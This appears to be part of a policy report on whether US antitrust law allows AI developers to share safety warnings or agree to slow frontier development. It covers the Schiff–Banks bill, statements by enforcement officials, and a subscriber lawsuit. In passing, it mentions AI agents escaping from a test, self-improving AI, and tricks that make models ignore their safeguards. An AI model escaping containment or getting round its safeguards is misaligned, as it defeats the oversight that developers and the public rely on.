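Supporters include Google, the health sector's information-sharing centre and several think tanks. Google was the only frontier developer that the sponsors quoted or listed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good reason for outsiders to support the bill even if they doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle.

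### Objections

Most published criticism is about AI exemptions in general, not the text of this bill. But the text gives both company lawyers and critics of the industry reason to worry.

A company's lawyer would find the risks vaguely defined, because the definitions rely on words such as "substantially" and "significant", and on the "potential" for harm, which is hard to measure in a model that nobody has released. The sponsors could answer that a list of exact test scores would be out of date within months. They also tightened some of the amendment's wording in the bill, which requires a "substantial" risk from self-improving AI where the amendment required only a "reasonable" one. But companies would bear the burden of proof, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing in doubtful cases.

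The same lawyer would notice that the exemption is a defence. As with purpose under CISA 2015, a company might have to hand over years of internal messages and go to trial to prove its good faith. If it failed, it could owe three times the plaintiff's loss. The burden of proof is a safeguard against abuse, as Just Security says, and the plaintiff would first have to show that the conduct broke antitrust law. That would be difficult if the companies had exchanged biology questions, but much easier if they had agreed to a delay, because they would have put the restriction in writing. The engineers who most need quick permission to call a rival would therefore get less certainty than the bill's supporters suggest.

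Other critics fear that safety will be a cover for collusion. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article published before the bill, argues that developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes it. Just Security replies that the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice and the threat of an injunction make abuse highly unlikely. This reply is convincing for information sharing, where price and cost data stay outside the exemption, but weaker for agreements on delays. A customer or start-up harmed by a secret agreement might never learn of it, and the one official who knew could stop a sincere agreement only by showing an increase in AI risk.

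Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Just Security points out that the Schiff–Banks bill would protect small developers too, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum. Small developers could also gain customers while the leaders held back a model. But the bill doesn't oblige the leaders to include anyone, so they could share valuable research only with each other.

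Current and former federal antitrust officials have also doubted that AI companies need an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The delay exemption might not cover the most ambitious proposals for slowing AI development. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow development of frontier models until safety research caught up, partly because AI was speeding up the creation of its own successors. The fifth risk covers self-improving AI, but companies would have to name a specific risk in their notice, and a general wish for more time might not qualify. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that companies in such agreements would also face risks under trade secret law, export controls, state AI laws and directors' duties to shareholders, none of which the bill would remove.

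### Status and the defence bill

At the end of July, the bill had one Republican co-sponsor and no recorded action beyond its introduction in the Senate, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The defence bill offered a faster route, because Congress passes one every year. The July amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later. The next day, the Senate failed to begin debate on the defence bill, so it could not vote on the amendment right away.

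Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Her headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes it only as something they sought, so the exemption may not have survived the negotiations.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Lawmakers were negotiating a final version in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. They had not published its text by 4 December, so it was not yet clear whether it would include an AI exemption.

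If it isn't, the Schiff–Banks bill will expire with this Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff's party will then control both chambers, but its plans for AI legislation are unsettled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

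## Guidance without a new exemption: the enforcers' position in 2026

If Congress leaves AI out of the defence bill, any cooperation between developers will have to comply with existing antitrust law. The officials who enforce that law think developers can cooperate within it. Amodei called for an antitrust waiver on 12 September 2026, and within a week the FTC chairman, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and a predecessor of each had all doubted that AI companies need special treatment.

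### What the officials said

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was the most hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington on 15 September, according to Mondaq. A moat, in business, is a barrier to competitors. Large developers were asking the government for safety rules, which they could probably afford to follow more easily than a start-up could, and for permission to agree among themselves on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the combination made Ferguson doubt their sincerity.

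Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, had written the day before that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Enforcers can use those laws to punish a company that sells such a product, but that doesn't settle whether companies may warn each other about one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, addressed that question in a podcast of 19 September, saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

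Stanley Woodward, the current head of the division and the third-ranking official in the Justice Department, was the only one of the four to offer the companies anything. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to address threats from AI. He added that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish-language news report.

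That had changed by 7 October, when *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. An updated policy statement could not give them an exemption that broad.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Kanter's argument is the strongest of the four, and he is probably right about most security warnings. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff has to show that an exchange harmed competition. A description of an attack, or of a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, doesn't help a rival raise prices. For information like this, an exemption would add little beyond reassurance.

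The developers' behaviour supports him too, since companies don't usually announce talks that their lawyers think are illegal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in mid-September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Huamani reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

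Perfil gives no details of what the three companies discussed. In June, Meserole had told Congress that antitrust worries kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Both accounts can be true if the lawyers allowed the talks but restricted the agenda.

Some people outside government doubt that existing law leaves so much room. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that Project Glasswing, an alliance whose corporate partners share sensitive information and best practices on security, risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. The article lists information sharing beside price-fixing and boycotts as conduct that section 1 prohibits. This overstates the danger, because courts normally weigh the effects of an information exchange before condemning it. But a plaintiff's lawyer could make the same argument, and a cautious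 company would have to plan for it.

### What the Chamber's experts preferred

In its survey *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption, but that the agencies should explain how existing law applies.

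The Chamber quoted seven survey answers without names and didn't say how many experts had replied, so the survey isn't a poll in the usual sense. It also asked only about joint slowdowns, which are much harder to defend than warnings. An expert who thinks ordinary antitrust law can handle a slowdown would presumably say the same about a report of stolen passwords.

One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another expected Congress to write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw its guidance. A third thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. This expert admitted that the lack of an exemption may discourage some cooperation that would be good for competition, but thought the loss worth accepting to avoid cluttering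 the law with special exceptions.

Agencies like guidance because they can withdraw it, but that also means companies can't rely on it for long. A company deciding whether to join a sharing arrangement has to consider lawsuits that might come years later, under different officials.

### How quickly the agencies can answer

The agencies can give companies more certainty without Congress in three ways. They can issue a policy statement, which applies to a whole category of conduct and requires no application. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, and the FTC can issue its equivalent, an advisory opinion, but these cover only the proposal an applicant describes.

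Letters and opinions take too long to help during a live attack. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another thought a business review letter well suited to the problem but had little confidence in today's agencies. But speed matters less for a standing arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum took a year over its information-sharing agreement, so waiting a few more months for a letter would not have been a great burden. The agreement's short list of categories and permitted uses resembles the proposals that the department cleared in 2000 and 2014. There is no public sign that the Forum has asked for a letter.

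A policy statement would be better for urgent warnings because companies could rely on it without applying. The FTC's January 2025 statement on the antitrust exemption for workers who organise shows the limits of such statements. As Mondaq explains, an agency may say how it interprets an exemption Congress has made, but it cannot make a new one.

The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department already publish guidance on how they read CISA 2015, and could add examples of distillation through false accounts or of AI agents escaping from a test. Judges would still decide what the act means, but a company sued by a customer could cite both a statute that binds the court and the government's explanation of it. That would be a stronger position than relying on an agency's promise not to sue. Adding examples could not bring the pathogen finding within the act.

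### The missing guidelines

The collaboration guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2000 were the main document explaining the law to rivals planning a joint project. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Khan and Kanter, two of the people who now say that existing law is adequate, led the agencies at the time. The withdrawal didn't make any collaboration illegal, but it left lawyers to work from court decisions and narrower statements like the one on cybersecurity.

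The agencies began their inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines have to cover subjects that hardly existed in 2000, such as algorithms that set prices.

The gap matters more for AI safety than it did for cybersecurity. The 2014 statement covers companies sharing technical details about attacks with each other. AI developers also want to design tests together, compare the results and agree on what counts as a good safeguard. The old guidelines were for joint projects like these, so an updated cybersecurity statement would answer only some of the developers' questions.

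Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety by mid-November, two months after Woodward said the administration was considering it. The Chamber's experts were still saying that such guidance would be welcome.

### The plaintiffs whom guidance cannot stop

Even good guidance would bind only the agencies, and a company can satisfy the federal government and still lose to state attorneys general. This happened to Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, in a monopoly case unrelated to information sharing. The Justice Department settled its case in 2026, but a group of states carried on, and in April a federal jury found that Live Nation had violated antitrust law, Semafor reported.

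The federal position can also change quickly. Gail Slater left the Antitrust Division after less than a year as its head. Omeed Assefi, who replaced her as acting head, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" for companies that cooperate, but by September Woodward had the job.

Private plaintiffs are the greater worry. The four subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown filed their case in the federal district court for Northern California on 18 September, the day after Woodward made his offer. They live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim that the slowdown makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition.

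The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also rely on a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

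This is weak evidence of a deal. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the other executives endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal, so it is hard to say exactly what they all agreed to. The July statement was a request to the government, and American courts generally allow rivals to lobby together. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies seeking regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, before Amodei's essay appeared, so a later delay might have nothing to do with him.

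But rivals can make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and antitrust lawyers tell their clients to avoid behaviour like a public invitation followed by public acceptance within hours. The plaintiffs will need to show that at least some of the companies held back from something they would otherwise have done.

The court has so far ruled only on procedure, not on the merits of the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The subscribers opposed both on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

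Guidance could not have prevented this lawsuit, and that is the best argument for a statute. But the subscribers sued over an alleged agreement on pace, not over one developer warning another about an attack. None of the four officials had offered to approve such an agreement. The case gives developers good reason to be careful when discussing pace, but much less reason to keep quiet about a software flaw. A nervous lawyer may still restrict both kinds of discussion, because a plaintiff who gets access to a company's internal messages can read about all its meetings with rivals.

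### The waiver that Amodei wanted

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight describes in detail. In the first, outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. This step requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. In the third, governments, including undemocratic ones, would accept limits and inspections.

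The antitrust problem arises in the second step, when developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety checks before its developer could train it further or release it. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

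Amodei accepted that this would need the government's help. He wrote that officials would not have to attend the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The request covers only conversations, and only some of them, but its subject is much less narrow. Miller reads it as a request to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and future product plans are among the most sensitive things rivals can discuss.

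The agencies also can't waive the rights of private plaintiffs or states unless Congress gives them that power. Even if they had issued a waiver on 12 September, the subscribers could still have filed their case on the 18th. Amodei would need a statute, such as the Schiff–Banks bill, which would exempt agreed delays, but some in Congress strongly oppose an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

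### Why agreements on pace divide people

People who agree that developers should warn each other about attacks often disagree about the pace of AI development, because they disagree about how competition affects safety. Amodei and the signatories of the July statement think that rivalry makes it hard for any one company to be careful. Kanter says that AI firms don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. The subscribers go further, arguing that competition keeps each company accountable and that a joint slowdown is a "shortcut" that removes this accountability. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Developers don't need to settle this disagreement to share the address of a malicious server.

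A warning helps the company that receives it even if every other company ignores it, but a slowdown works only if nearly all the leading developers join. The more of them join, the fewer alternatives their customers have, so the agreements most likely to reduce the danger also most resemble a cartel.

Guidance is a poor way to resolve this. The agencies can plausibly say, as they did in 2014, that a technical warning doesn't reduce competition, but that reasoning doesn't plausibly extend to an agreement meant to delay products that competition would have brought out sooner. They would have to argue that safety justifies the loss of competition, and one of the Chamber's experts pointed out that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out that kind of balancing.

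Holland & Knight also cites a 1990 Supreme Court decision against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court condemned the boycott without weighing that benefit. Developers could reply that, unlike the lawyers, they were not demanding more money, but they would still be asking a judge to accept a good purpose as an excuse.

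### Where information sharing ends

The officials did not say exactly where the boundary lies, but an article on Mondaq divides the topics roughly. Threat indicators, weaknesses in models, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble the cybersecurity information that the agencies approved in 2014. Discussions of capabilities, release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation are closer to conduct that antitrust law forbids.

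The pathogen warning belongs on both lists because it concerns both a malicious use and a capability. None of the four officials addressed this case in the remarks that Mondaq collected, and it is the case developers most need an answer on.

Whether each developer still makes its own decisions after a conversation is a more useful test than what the conversation was about. Companies that design an evaluation together still decide for themselves, but companies that agree to hold back any model above a certain score do not, however technical their discussions were. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down together from companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

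The difficult case is a developer that tells its rivals what it plans to do on its own. "We are holding this model back until the autumn" is not an agreement, but if a rival then announces a delay too, the message becomes evidence of an agreement. A developer can avoid most of this risk by telling its rivals what it has found but not what it intends to do about it.
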